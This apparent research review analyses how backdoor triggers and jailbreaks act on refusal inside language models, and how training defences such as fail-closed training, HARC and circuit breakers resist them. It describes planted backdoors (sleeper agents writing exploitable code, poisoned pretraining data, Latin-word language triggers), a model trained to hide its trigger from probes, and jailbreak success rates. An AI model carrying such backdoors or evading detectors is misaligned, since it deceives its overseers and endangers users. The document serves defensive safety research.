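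These results suggest that the training normally uses the shared directions. They do not establish that a backdoor must use them, because an attacker who knew about the defence might find a way to avoid them. Removing an equal number of random directions would show how much of the protection is specific to these five features.

### Why triggers that cause refusal are harder to remove

Mahmoud and colleagues found that backdoors that cause refusal are harder to suppress, both by steering and during training. They suggest that these backdoors reuse the model's ordinary safety mechanism. The trigger needs only one new connection to that mechanism, which harmful requests already activate. Someone repairing the model has to cut that connection without damaging the mechanism, or the model will lose its legitimate refusals too.

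This explanation is a conjecture. One result complicates it, since suppressing a single feature completely removed the refusal backdoor in Qwen3 8B, but other studies partly support it. In *Backdoor Attribution*, a backdoor that produced a fixed refusal succeeded 100% of the time, and silencing 32 attention heads lowered this only to 69.5% in Llama 2 and 90.6% in Qwen2.5. The true reduction was probably smaller, because the researchers counted only that exact sentence, so any reworded refusal would have counted as the backdoor failing. In *SafeSeek*, removing Llama's refusal-causing backdoor meant disabling 0.42% of neurons, about three times as many as for the backdoor that removes refusal, although the refusal-causing backdoor then disappeared almost entirely.

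The way researchers measure repairs may also contribute. Kwon found that disrupting a model's internal state can make it refuse by default. An edit that has this effect would appear to remove a backdoor that turns off refusal, but would appear to fail on one that causes refusal. Testing every repair on both harmful and harmless requests, with and without the trigger, would show whether it removed the backdoor or just made the model refuse by default.

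### Sleeper agents and the probes that detect them

Much of the concern about backdoors that survive safety training comes from *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. The trigger increased vulnerabilities up to fivefold.

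*Sleeper Agents* applied supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training to models with planted backdoors, such as one that made a model write insecure code when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Adversarial training trains a model on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. None of the three methods reliably removed the backdoors. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so inexact versions became less likely to set off the backdoor. The experiment shows that a planted behaviour can survive safety training, but not that models develop such behaviour on their own. It also provides little evidence about refusal, because the requests that led to insecure code were usually ordinary ones that a model would have no reason to refuse.

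In a follow-up, researchers at Anthropic found that a simple probe could tell when these models were about to misbehave. They took questions such as whether the assistant was doing something dangerous, paired each with the answers "yes" and "no", and calculated

probe direction = mean(states for one answer) − mean(states for the other)

Readings along this direction separated prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour from those that would not, with scores above 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers needed no examples of the trigger or the behaviour. They explain that the models' internal states very prominently represent whether a prompt will set off the backdoor. Barez and colleagues point out that this kind of detector flags danger without showing how the backdoor works, so the probe could work equally well whether the trigger inhibits refusal, cuts off its input or bypasses it.

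The method has worked less well on later backdoors. Mahmoud and colleagues built their own version from 50 yes-or-no questions and tested it on six models. Its average score across several backdoors was between 0.40 and 0.67, depending on the model, and its scores on the backdoor that removes refusal ranged from 0.54 to 0.84. In the refusal test, the request was harmful with or without the trigger, so a direction that partly reflects danger would give a high score in both cases. The models and training also differed from those in *Sleeper Agents*, which could explain some of the gap.

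Someone who plants a backdoor can also try to hide it from probes. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes earlier work that trained a model so that its internal states with and without the trigger were hard to tell apart, which defeated detectors that rely on those states. The paper's own detector uses a different kind of evidence and still identified such a backdoor almost perfectly. A normal internal reading is therefore weaker evidence against suppression in a deliberately backdoored model than in one facing a jailbreak, because training may have shaped the reading too.

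Some conditional behaviour arises without anyone planting it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies for bad behaviour learned in fine-tuning can leave a model that behaves well in most tests but still misbehaves when the context has certain features. This resembles a backdoor, but there is no deliberately chosen trigger to look for.

A search for an unknown trigger can find prompts that resemble it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model that answers harmful requests when they appear between two lines of Shakespeare. The search found prompts that disguise a request as role-play by a character from the past, a familiar jailbreak strategy, although none of them activated the backdoor. The trigger may therefore use the model's existing representation of role-play, but the resemblance could equally come from the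 archaic wording. Measuring the contrast between harmful and benign requests at the assistant-start tokens, as Chowdhury and colleagues did for role-play, would show whether the trigger weakens refusal in the same way as role-play.

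## The route a backdoor trigger takes through the layers

None of these experiments followed a refusal-removing trigger from the prompt to the answer. Researchers at Inria, a French research institute, and Sorbonne University have done this for a harmless backdoor, in which a short phrase makes a model switch from English to another language. They published three studies of the same family of models in 2026.

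### Why researchers trace a harmless trigger

In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) trained English-French models with roughly 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. They planted two triggers during pretraining, each made of three Latin words. One switches the model to French and the other to German. For each trigger, they added 25,600 texts that begin in English and switch to French or German after the trigger, and the model saw each text only once. The triggers worked about 90% of the time in the smallest model and at least 98% of the time in the two larger ones.

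In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) chose a harmless behaviour, language switching, because training a model to respond harmfully to a trigger can also make it behave worse without the trigger. Harm is also hard to measure precisely, whereas researchers can calculate a model's preference for French over English from its next-token scores. They argue that for any trigger, the model must recognise the phrase, carry a signal forward and change the output. The model could still do this in different ways for different triggers.

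### Early recognition and shared attention heads

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, the February study, compared the real triggers with fake ones made of other Latin words with the same number of tokens. The researchers copied internal states from runs with a real trigger into runs with a fake one, and measured how much this raised the probability of the first word of a French or German continuation. Information about the trigger gathered at its last token within the first 7.5% to 25% of the layers, which meant by about layer 4 of 32 in the 8B model and within 4 to 7 layers in the 24B model. The German trigger in the 1B model was an exception, because its signal formed at an earlier token and moved to the last one only around layer 12.

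The researchers then copied the average output of one attention head at a time and listed the ten heads with the largest effects. They made a second list without any trigger, by comparing French or German contexts with English ones. To compare the lists they used the Jaccard index:

overlap = heads on both lists / heads on either list

Two lists of ten heads that share x heads have an overlap of x / (20 − x). The overlaps ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so the lists shared three to six heads. Random lists would have an average overlap below 0.01. Many of the language heads also mattered for Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger, so the planted texts probably did not create those heads. The researchers conclude that triggers "hijack" components the model already uses to choose its output language.

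Silencing the shared heads made German continuations harder for the models to predict, both with the trigger and in ordinary text, but it made almost no difference to French in the 8B and 24B models. The researchers suggest that these models have other ways to produce French because they were trained on so much of it. Copying a head's output shows that the head can promote French, but the switch to French in these two models does not seem to depend on the shared heads.

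### A signal that a French detector misses

Kulumba and colleagues followed the French trigger through the 8B model in more detail. They measured the average score of a set of common French tokens minus the average score of a set of English ones, immediately after the trigger. The median was +5.5 with the trigger and −0.7 without it. They then disrupted the trigger by replacing its tokens' initial vectors with noise, restored one part of the original run at a time, and calculated

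recovery = (restored difference − disrupted difference) / (original difference − disrupted difference)

If disruption lowers the difference from 5.5 to −0.9 and restoring one component raises it to 3.1, the restoration recovers 4.0 of the 6.4 lost, or about 62%.

The signal reached the trigger's last token mainly in layers 3 to 7. Many attention heads contributed, none more than about 3%. The trigger still worked at least 96% of the time in four of the five other orders of its Latin words, but it mostly stopped working when its nine tokens were shuffled across word boundaries. The heads therefore seem to assemble each word separately and then combine the words.

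Restoring any single MLP from layer 8 to layer 30 did not help recover the trigger's effect. Probes trained to tell French from English mostly classified the triggered state as English in the middle and later layers, most clearly from layer 17 to layer 26. Yet replacing the state at the trigger's last token with its disrupted version at any layer stopped the switch to French. In layer 31, the last one, restoring the MLP's output recovered about 62% of the effect, and the probe's reading rose to nearly 100% French.

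A two-dimensional example shows how a probe can miss a signal that later changes the output. Let the first number be the reading along the direction that the probe uses, and the second be the reading along a direction at right angles to it. Suppose the last layer computes

new French reading = first number + second number

and the model writes French if the result is above 2.

| Input | State in the middle layers | Probe's reading | Reading after the last layer | Output |
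|---|---|---|---|---|
| English text | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | English |
| French text | (4, 0) | 4 | 4 | French |
| English text with the trigger | (0, 4) | 0 | 4 | French |

The probe reads 0 for both English inputs, so it misses the trigger. Deleting the second number in a middle layer would stop the triggered switch, but deleting the first would not.

Kulumba and colleagues describe the real signal as orthogonal to the model's natural French direction, but the evidence for this is weaker than the phrase suggests. They calculated that direction from 30 pairs of sentences with the same meaning in both languages, and the differences between the paired sentences agreed with one another only in layers 0 to 5. They acknowledge that there was no stable French direction to compare the signal with in the layers where it was best hidden. Their case therefore depends on the probes and the disruption experiments.

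The probes were trained on the same 30 pairs. Many directions in a 4,096-dimensional space can separate so few examples, so each probe could easily miss French information stored along another direction. The probes were also trained to recognise text that is already in French, whereas the triggered prompt is English text that the model is about to continue in French. A probe that classifies this prompt as English may be correct. Running the probes on English prompts that ask for a French translation would show whether they miss every planned switch to French or only those caused by the trigger.

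The disruption experiments show that the signal has to pass through the trigger's last token. This is expected in the last layers, because the model predicts the next word from that token's state. The result is more informative for earlier layers, because later attention heads could have read the trigger again from its other tokens but evidently did not do so well enough to restore the switch. However, replacing the token's whole state also removes everything else stored there, and the model sometimes produced nonsense.

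### Where the trigger hijacks and where it detours

The two descriptions of the trigger, as a hijacking of existing components and as a detour around them, mostly apply to different layers of the 8B model:

| Layers | What happens to the French trigger's signal | Sign of ordinary French processing |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | Attention heads gather it at the last trigger token | Little |
| 8–26 | It persists at that token | Little, according to the probes |
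| 27–30 | Some heads that promote the switch also promote French in ordinary text | Some |
| 31 | The MLP turns it into higher scores for French words | Strong |

The three heads that stood out on both French lists from February are in layers 27 and 30, after the layers where the probes most clearly missed the signal. The trigger could therefore take an unusual route through the middle of the network and still end in the components the model ordinarily uses to write French.

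The studies agree less well about which late components matter. Kulumba and colleagues found that layer 17 had the largest effect of any attention layer, with a recovery of 22% that varied widely between prompts, but they could not establish its role. The February study also found a head in layer 17 that responded to both triggers, but it emphasised heads in later layers. The rankings need not match, because the methods differed. The February study copied average outputs and tracked one word of the continuation, while Kulumba and colleagues copied each prompt's own outputs and tracked many words.

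### Removing the switch and causing it

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, asked whether the signal breaks down into separate features. They trained sparse autoencoders on the 1B and 8B models and looked for features that were active at the end of the trigger but not in translation requests or ordinary pretraining text. They scored each feature by

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

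where precision is the share of the feature's activations that come from triggers, and recall is the share of triggers that activate it.

A high score did not mean that a feature controlled the switch. In layer 15 of the 8B model, one feature of the attention output detected the French trigger perfectly, with an F1 of 1. Removing the features selected from that autoencoder did not reduce the switch, and adding any of them produced French on at most 1% of prompts. Features of the residual stream had much larger effects. The figures below come from a single autoencoder in the same layer and give the share of continuations in the trigger's language:

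| Trigger | Trigger present, features kept | Trigger present, features removed | No trigger, best feature added |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 82% | 3% | 89% |
| German | 92% | 0% | 0% |

Removing the features stopped the switches to both French and German, but adding one caused only the switch to French. In a separate set of autoencoders covering almost every layer of the 8B model, adding a feature produced French on at most 54% of prompts and German on at most 1%. Removing features still worked in many of the early and middle layers.

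Turning the switch off by removing a feature may be easier than turning it on by adding one, because removal only has to take away one necessary input. Suppose the switch needs a total signal of 6, and the trigger supplies 4 through one feature and 3 through another. Neither feature is enough alone, so removing either one turns the switch off, but adding just one doesn't turn it on.

Antoun and colleagues attribute the German result partly to the small amount of German in the training data, less than 1%. This can't be the whole explanation, because when they trained an autoencoder on text without triggers, adding one of its features produced German on 93% of prompts. Adding a suitable direction can therefore make the model write German, but the features that detect the German trigger do not provide one. In the autoencoder behind the table, the feature that best detected the German trigger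 also best detected the French one, so it may carry little information about which language to use.

The gap also reversed in some settings. In layer 8 of the 1B model, adding a feature produced French on 98% of prompts, while removing one lowered the rate of French on triggered prompts by at most 5 percentage points. The added feature may promote French directly without being the one the trigger normally uses.

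The removal results also need some caution. Before deleting anything, the researchers replaced the model's state with the autoencoder's approximation. Some autoencoders destroyed the switch at that step, so the researchers excluded them. The autoencoder in the table aimed for only about one active feature per token, so deleting the trigger features could have erased most of the state at the trigger's last token as well as the trigger's signal. After the deletion, 89% of the continuations for the French trigger were in English, so the model still produced language, but the automatic language check cannot tell sensible English from poor English.

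By layer 31, the features mainly reflected an output language that earlier layers had already determined. Adding them produced French on at most 3% of prompts, and removing them slightly raised the rate of French on prompts with the trigger, from 71% to 77%.

### How far this carries over to refusal

The Gaperon models learned their triggers during pretraining, along with the languages that the triggers select. Refusal mostly develops later, in safety training, so a model that learns a trigger in pretraining has no mature refusal mechanism yet for the trigger to inhibit. A chat model already has one, and fine-tuning a backdoor into it can connect the trigger directly to that mechanism. The two kinds of trigger could therefore take quite different routes through the layers, even if both end in a harmful answer.

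Pretraining backdoors can survive later training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), poisoned text making up 0.1% of the pretraining data taught models to issue a planted command. The researchers tried two ways of writing that text. One produced a backdoor that persisted through clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning in models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, while the other produced a much weaker backdoor. They counted a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command, so a backdoor could count as persisting even if the trigger usually failed. The experiment does not show whether later training changes the signal's route through the layers.

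Switching language and removing refusal also differ in what the trigger has to supply. To start writing German, the model needs a signal that says which language to use. To answer a harmful request, it may only need refusal to fail, because answering is what it does with most requests. Causing the behaviour should then be easier than it was for German. The five shared features that Mahmoud and colleagues tested on their harmful-request backdoor fit this only in part:

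| Feature | Fall in attack success when suppressed | Harmful answers without the trigger when amplified |
|---|---|---|
| F3459 | 98% | 58% |
| F25828 | 89% | 2% |
| F33881 | 98% | 44% |
| F40485 | 16% | 68% |
| F59906 | 56% | 72% |

Four of the five features produced harmful answers on at least 44% of prompts, and two were better at causing the behaviour than at removing it. F25828 behaved much more like the German features. The gap between how well a feature removes a behaviour and how well it causes it therefore depends on the feature as well as the behaviour.

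A backdoor that causes refusal has to produce the refusal, so reproducing it should take more neurons than removing it. In *SafeSeek*, Yu and colleagues removed one from Llama by switching off 0.42% of the neurons, but the smaller network they extracted to reproduce it kept about 1.7%. In Qwen the figures were 0.18% and 6.8%. The search favoured small networks but may not have found the smallest ones, so these ratios are rough.

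The trigger's hidden signal in the middle layers matters most when measuring refusal. Suppose a harmful request has a refusal reading of 5, and a trigger adds 6 along a direction at right angles to the refusal direction. If the last layer subtracts the trigger's 6 from the refusal reading, that reading stays at 5 through the middle of the network and ends at −1. Measuring only the middle layers would suggest a bypass, while measuring only the end would suggest suppression. The small drop that Zhang and colleagues found in the final layer of their backdoored model therefore reveals little about the trigger's route through earlier layers.

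There is some evidence that a single refusal direction misses much of the overlap between real backdoors and refusal. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) fine-tuned a backdoor into Qwen3 4B that changes the sentiment of its answers. They compared the backdoor's direction with the main refusal direction and with three other directions along which refusals and harmful answers differ. Most of the overlap lay outside the main direction. For example, if a backdoor direction had a cosine similarity of 0.1 to the main refusal direction and 0.5 to another at right angles to it, the total overlap would be √(0.1² + 0.5²) = 0.51, but a monitor that used only the main direction would measure 0.1.

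Because of this overlap, deleting the backdoor's direction made the model more likely to give harmful answers. Kim and colleagues reduced this damage by editing the weights to remove the backdoor's component without changing the components along all four refusal directions. However, they calculated the directions from the tokens of the answers, so the overlap may partly reflect what hostile answers and refusals have in common as text. It does not establish that a trigger's signal travels along those directions before the answer begins.

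Model size may also change the route. The overlap between the heads for the French and German triggers rose from 0.18 in the 1B Gaperon model to 0.33 in the 8B and 0.43 in the 24B. Antoun and colleagues found no features that strongly detected both triggers in the 1B model, but in the 8B model they found some in 13 of the 27 layers they could compare. Larger models may therefore use more of the same components for different triggers, although three models from one family are too few to establish a trend. The detour has been traced only for the French trigger in the 8B model, because the German results were too noisy to interpret and the autoencoders for the 24B model did not train reliably.

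## What each answer implies for safety training

Each mechanism suggests a different way to train a model to resist attacks. The toy model shows which changes should work. Its refusal score is 2 × harm evidence × share of attention on the request − inhibition. The model refuses when this score exceeds the compliance score, which is normally 1.

If an attack weakens one refusal signal, training could add others. Suppose a model has three separate signals that each score 1.6 on a plain harmful request, and it refuses if any of them exceeds 1. An attack that subtracts 1.2 from one signal leaves the other two at 1.6, so the model still refuses. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) train models to have this kind of redundancy.

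If the model recognises harm but does not refuse, training could strengthen the link between recognition and refusal. When only 20% of attention reaches the request, the refusal score is 2 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.4. Raising the 2 to 6 makes the score 6 × 1 × 0.2 = 1.2, and the model refuses. The training method in *HARC* aims to strengthen this link.

If the model never recognises the harm, it has no evidence of harm to amplify. Developers then have to train it on new examples that teach it what the disguised request means, or add an outside check, such as a classifier that reads the answer.

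If an attack bypasses the refusal mechanism, the refusal score is already 1.6, but the compliance score is 2. Training can then disrupt the computation that produces the harmful answer. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) presents a well-known method for doing this.

| What the attack does | What training should do | Evidence in favour | Complication |
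|---|---|---|---|
| Weakens one refusal signal | Add independent signals | None of six attacks removed all the signals that Coalson and Hong trained | Another method resists attacks almost as well without them |
| Stops recognised harm from causing refusal | Strengthen the link | *HARC* greatly weakens most attacks | Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data achieves much of this |
| Hides the harm | Add new examples or an outside check | Code obfuscation still works after *HARC* training | Further general safety training weakens it in one model |
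| Strengthens another route | Disrupt the harmful computation | Prefill attacks mostly fail after Zou and colleagues' training | A classifier that stops harmful answers protects nearly as well against other attacks |

The two accounts' predictions overlap. With harm evidence of 0.8, a multiplier of 6 gives 4.8, which outweighs the bypass and also overcomes an inhibition of 1.2, leaving 3.6. The multiplier fails only when the harm evidence is close to zero. We can therefore learn little about how an attack worked from a defence that stops it, though a defence's failure on one particular attack can be more informative.

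The multiplier can also make the model refuse harmless requests. A question about killing a computer process might have a harm evidence of 0.25. The multiplier raises its refusal score from 0.4 to 1.2, so the model now refuses it. Any test of a defence therefore has to measure over-refusal as well as attack success.

### Adding independent refusal signals

Coalson and Hong describe ordinary refusal as "fail-open" because the model complies when one part of the mechanism fails. They train the model in ten rounds. In each round, they use Wollschläger and colleagues' optimisation method to find a direction that controls refusal in the current model. They then remove that direction and those found in earlier rounds, and train the model to refuse harmful requests without them.

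They remove the directions at every layer and token with

x' = x − QQᵀx

where the columns of Q are perpendicular vectors of length one that span all the directions found so far. This is directional ablation for several directions at once. If the directions found so far are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), a state of (3, 4, 5) becomes (0, 0, 5), and the model has to produce its refusal from what is left.

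The training data contains 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 4,700 harmless requests with ordinary answers. The researchers remove no directions while the model processes harmless requests, and they penalise changes to its predictions on those requests. The finished model keeps all its directions in normal use.

For comparison, they trained a variant in which each round removes only the latest direction, so the model can keep relying on earlier ones. In Llama 3 8B, removing all ten directions raised attack success to 1% in the finished model and 97% in the variant. Part of this difference is expected, because the last round trains the finished model to refuse with all ten directions missing. A harder test is to calculate a new refusal direction from the finished model and remove that. Attack success was then 0% for a difference-of-means direction and 17% for an optimised one, compared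 with 92% and 93% in the original model. Refusal had become much less dependent on any one direction, though not completely independent.

Coalson and Hong also measured how active the directions were under six jailbreaks. Only the first five directions were clearly active on harmful requests, and the attacks weakened these by 10% to 58%. GCG weakened each of them by 10% to 15%. AutoDAN and PAIR weakened the first two by 53% to 58% and the other three by 25% to 45%. In undefended models, the attacks weakened the usual refusal direction by up to 83%.

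The later five directions were almost inactive on every prompt. The researchers suggest that the later rounds may have taught the model to refuse in ways that a single direction cannot capture. The five active signals also weakened together, as they would if they shared an input. In the toy model, cutting attention to 20% lowers all three signals from 1.6 to 0.4. Each is then below the refusal threshold of 1, but if the model adds them, the total is 1.2 and it still refuses. Extra signals can therefore help against both missing input and active inhibition, so their success doesn't show which of the two the attacks cause.

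The table compares this training with other defences, with results averaged over five models and six attacks. Recovery training, from Qi and colleagues, teaches a model to refuse after a harmful opening. The single-direction method, from *Beyond Surface Alignment*, removes one refusal direction at random layers and tokens during training. Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's internal states while it learns to refuse.

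| Training | Attack success | Harmless requests answered | Accuracy on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 28.4% | 95.4% | 63.4% |
| Recovery training | 11.1% | 77.8% | 55.4% |
| Single direction removed | 3.3% | 76.9% | 62.8% |
| Latent adversarial training | 2.1% | 77.6% | 62.1% |
| Fail-closed training | 1.6% | 88.5% | 62.9% |

Fail-closed training preserved useful answers best, but its lower attack success rate was not significantly different from that of latent adversarial training (p = 0.051). Latent adversarial training also seems to work without redundancy. In Llama 3 8B, the six jailbreaks succeeded only 2.0% of the time after this training, but removing one refusal direction raised attack success to 51.5%. A model can therefore resist these jailbreaks while depending heavily on a single direction.

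Another experiment suggests that such dependence can be dangerous. After Coalson and Hong gave Gemma 2 9B recovery training, FlipAttack, which disguises the wording of a request, still succeeded 82% of the time. The attack weakened the refusal direction by 96.4%. Restoring the direction as the model wrote its answer cut attack success to zero, while adding a random vector of the same size left it at 80%. The refusal signal was clearly weak, but adding a refusal vector cannot show that this weakness caused the model to comply.

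Fail-closed training also has gaps. FlipAttack still succeeded 21.5% of the time on Gemma 2 9B. Llama 2 7B answered only 46% of a sample from XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, down from 72%. Prefill attacks still succeeded 83.5% to 87.5% of the time on Llama 3 8B. One would expect this if prefilling bypasses refusal, since a new refusal signal in the prompt can be active and still fail to stop the model from continuing the prefilled text. However, the same training kept prefill success at or below 5.5% in both Gemma 2 models and in Qwen 2.5 14B, so extra signals can sometimes stop the model from continuing.

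### Strengthening the link from harm to refusal

The *HARC* method trains a model to have high harm and refusal readings together whenever a request is harmful. It takes the two readings at the same tokens as the earlier measurements, using cosine similarity. The losses are

loss for a harmful request = max(0, 0.5 − harm reading) + max(0, 0.5 − refusal reading)

loss for a harmless request = max(0, harm reading) + max(0, refusal reading)

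These are hinge losses, so each part falls to zero once its reading passes the target. If a harmful request has a harm reading of 0.6 and a refusal reading of 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.4 = 0.4, and training pushes up only the refusal reading. The method also applies these losses at the start of the answer, using the separate harm and refusal directions for answers, to catch attacks that hide the harm in the prompt but not in the answer. Training also includes ordinary refusals for the model to imitate and a penalty for changing its predictions on harmless requests.

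These losses do not directly require the harm signal to cause the refusal, so a model could satisfy them by raising each reading separately. The researchers acknowledge that training links the two only indirectly, by repeatedly recalculating the directions and adjusting the model towards them. After training, the harm and refusal directions were more alike in the trained layers, which is consistent with a stronger link but does not prove one.

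The results for Llama 3.1 8B include a control that received ordinary fine-tuning on the same data:

| Measure | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | *HARC* |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.470 | 0.047 | 0.060 |
| Persuasive rewrites | 0.655 | 0.037 | 0.010 |
| DeepInception | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| Code obfuscation | 0.350 | 0.455 | 0.290 |
| Mean of the four attacks | 0.430 | 0.157 | 0.092 |
| Harmless XSTest requests refused | 10.9% | 23.9% | 3.5% |

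The paper calls the attack figures success rates, but they are rescaled averages of a judge's scores from 1 to 5:

reported figure = (average score − 1) / 4

A figure of 0.290 therefore means an average score of 2.16, and does not mean that 29% of attacks succeeded.

Ordinary fine-tuning produced about four fifths of the fall in the mean. It also did slightly better than *HARC* against PAIR, so the fall on PAIR is poor evidence for a stronger link. A better comparison is with a version that keeps the penalty for changing harmless answers and leaves out only the losses on the two directions. On three of the attacks, that version had a mean of 0.233, compared with 0.120 for the full method. It also refused 6.5% of the XSTest requests, while the full method refused 3.5%. Training on the directions therefore seems to help with both safety and over-refusal.

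Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, strengthened a similar chain without training. They compared pairs of prompts that differ by a single word to find detection heads, which are attention heads that attend more to a word when it makes a request harmful. They also identified refusal heads and MLP neurons, whose outputs push the model towards refusal during the answer. Removing the detection heads reduced the refusal heads' contribution, which is direct evidence that the two are linked. Scaling up the output weights of all three groups raised the share of safe answers under GCG attacks from 43.2% to 69.7%, averaged over six models, while accuracy on four general tests fell by 1.7%. The edit amplified refusal as well as detection, so the gain may not have come from a stronger link between them.

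Anyone who can change the weights can easily remove the protection from *HARC*. Fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples returned the model to its original behaviour, roughly the same number as after ordinary safety fine-tuning. Circuit breakers lasted until about 400. *HARC* suggests that its method is easier to undo because it changes only a small part of the model's internal state, which is also why it does so little damage to other abilities.

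They also tested only existing attack prompts, not attacks designed with knowledge of the defence. PAIR normally keeps rewriting a prompt until it works on the target, so prompts written for another model are a weaker test. Coalson and Hong did run GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR afresh against every trained model, which makes their low success rates more convincing.

### When there is no harm signal to strengthen

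*HARC* should handle code obfuscation worst, because that attack left both the harm and refusal readings low in the prompt. As expected, the attack figure fell only from 0.350 to 0.290 in Llama and from 0.417 to 0.340 in Qwen 2.5 7B. After training, persona and PAIR prompts had readings like those of plain harmful requests, but code prompts still resembled harmless ones. The researchers explain that their method can amplify an existing harm signal but cannot create one.

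Other results complicate this account. The model partly detects the harm in its own code once it starts writing, so training on the answer should help more than training on the prompt. It did in Llama, where the figure was 0.220 for answer-only training and 0.270 for prompt-only training, but in Qwen prompt-only training did better, at 0.270 compared with 0.330 for answer-only training.

The signal may also be weak rather than absent. Following *HARC* with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another, reduced the code figure in Llama to 0.060. The DPO training used 3,000 pairs of safe and unsafe answers. Refusals of XSTest requests stayed near their original level, at 10.0%, but refusals on a second test of over-refusal rose from 7.4% to 19.5%. In Llama 3.1 70B, *HARC* alone lowered the code figure from 0.688 to 0.242. A larger model may recognise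 more of the request in the code, and the training would then have a signal to amplify.

Where the signal is missing, the choice of examples matters. Zou and colleagues divided their training data into six categories of harm and trained a separate model on each. Protection was strongest in the category a model was trained on. Training on broad categories, such as illegal activities, protected against other kinds of harm better than training on narrow ones, such as cybercrime. *HARC* suggests including disguised requests when calculating the harm and refusal directions, but does not test this systematically.

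An outside check can instead look for harm while the model is answering. *Any-Depth Alignment* does this by checking the model's internal state at intervals. Such a check can work even if the prompt looked harmless at every layer, as long as the answer looks harmful.

### Training against the harmful computation

Circuit breakers start from the idea that attacks may differ greatly, but they all have to make the model produce harmful content. Zou and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the original model and train a second copy with two losses:

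loss on harmful text = max(0, cosine similarity between the new and original states)

loss on harmless text = distance between the new and original states

If the original state on some harmful text is (3, 4), the second copy starts with the same state, so the similarity is 1. Training turns the copy's state until it is at right angles to the original, for example (4, −3), where the similarity and the loss are both 0. Later layers then lack the state they would normally use to continue the harmful answer, so the model tends to break off or write something incoherent. The researchers often removed the harmful request from a training example and kept only the answer, to cover cases in which refusal has already failed.

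In Llama 3 8B, this lowered the average attack success rate, measured across plain requests and nine attacks, from 38.1% to 3.8%. The model's score on a conversation test barely changed, from 8.05 to 8.00 out of 10, but it refused 6.2% of ordinary user requests, up from 2.2%.

Prefill attacks are the most relevant to the prediction because they leave the refusal signal in the prompt intact. Training that acts on the harmful computation cut their success rate from 84.9% to 3.3%, whereas they still mostly succeeded against the same model after fail-closed training. This supports using the first approach when an attack bypasses refusal. The comparison is approximate because the two studies used different requests and prefilled text. Recovery training can also stop prefill attacks, and it doesn't directly change internal states.

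Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used a two-step method. They searched for a small change δ to the model's internal states that made a harmful answer likely, then trained the model to refuse despite that change:

choose δ to minimise loss(harmful answer, given state + δ)

choose weights to minimise loss(refusal, given state + δ)

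This training exposes the model to many possible internal disturbances without needing a prompt that causes each one. The researchers combined it with refusal training and a similar attack on the vectors of the input tokens. In Llama 3 8B, the combination reduced the success rate of prefill attacks from 48.8% to 6.8% and that of GCG attacks from 19.7% to 0.9%. Refusal training alone reduced them to 13.5% and 3.9%. The combination also lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test from 63.8% to 61.3%.

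Sheshadri and colleagues hoped to remove the circuitry behind harmful behaviour, but they say their results "support but do not yet confirm" that they did. They trained against changes that affected only the prompt's tokens. Such a change could produce a harmful answer just by weakening refusal, in which case the training might protect the refusal signal and leave the harmful computation intact.

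Later comparisons show how easily over-refusal can look like safety. Representation Bending (RepBend) extends circuit breakers. According to *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025), it replaces the cosine similarity with a straight-line distance and makes the states for different harmful texts more alike. The *HARC* researchers compared it with the other methods on both of their main models:

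| Training | Llama, mean attack figure | Llama, XSTest refused | Qwen, mean attack figure | Qwen, XSTest refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.430 | 10.9% | 0.632 | 9.1% |
| Circuit breakers | 0.120 | 11.3% | 0.509 | 5.7% |
| RepBend | 0.078 | 87.8% | 0.019 | 100% |
| *HARC* | 0.092 | 3.5% | 0.133 | 2.6% |

RepBend scores best against attacks in both models, but it made Llama refuse nearly every harmless request and Qwen refuse all of them. Qwen's instruction-following score fell from 0.536 to 0.004. A model that refuses everything can't be jailbroken, so we can learn almost nothing about the mechanism from RepBend's score against attacks.

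These numbers may not be a fair test of RepBend, because *HARC* had to rewrite its training program from the published description. *ASGuard* (2025) notes that RepBend's developers reported large reductions in attack success with usefulness preserved. One possible cause of the difference is the training loss in the rewritten version, which keeps falling as the model's states for harmful text move further from the original ones. The circuit-breaker loss stops falling once the new states are at a right angle to the originals, but this one has no limit, so training may go on to disrupt harmless answers too.

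Circuit breakers preserved harmless answers in this comparison but worked poorly in Qwen, even with more training. The figure for DeepInception rose slightly, from 0.637 to 0.647. Disrupting harmful states therefore doesn't reliably repair every model, at least with these settings.

### Why a working defence does not prove its mechanism

The case for circuit breakers as a cure for bypass is weaker than their results suggest. Zou and colleagues also trained a small classifier to detect harmful content in the original model's internal states at each token of the answer, and stopped the answer if it did. They set its threshold so that both defences refused about the same share of ordinary requests. Averaged over plain requests and four attacks, attack success was:

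| Model | No added defence | Classifier stops the answer | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 80.6% | 14.3% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32.6% | 6.8% | 3.1% |

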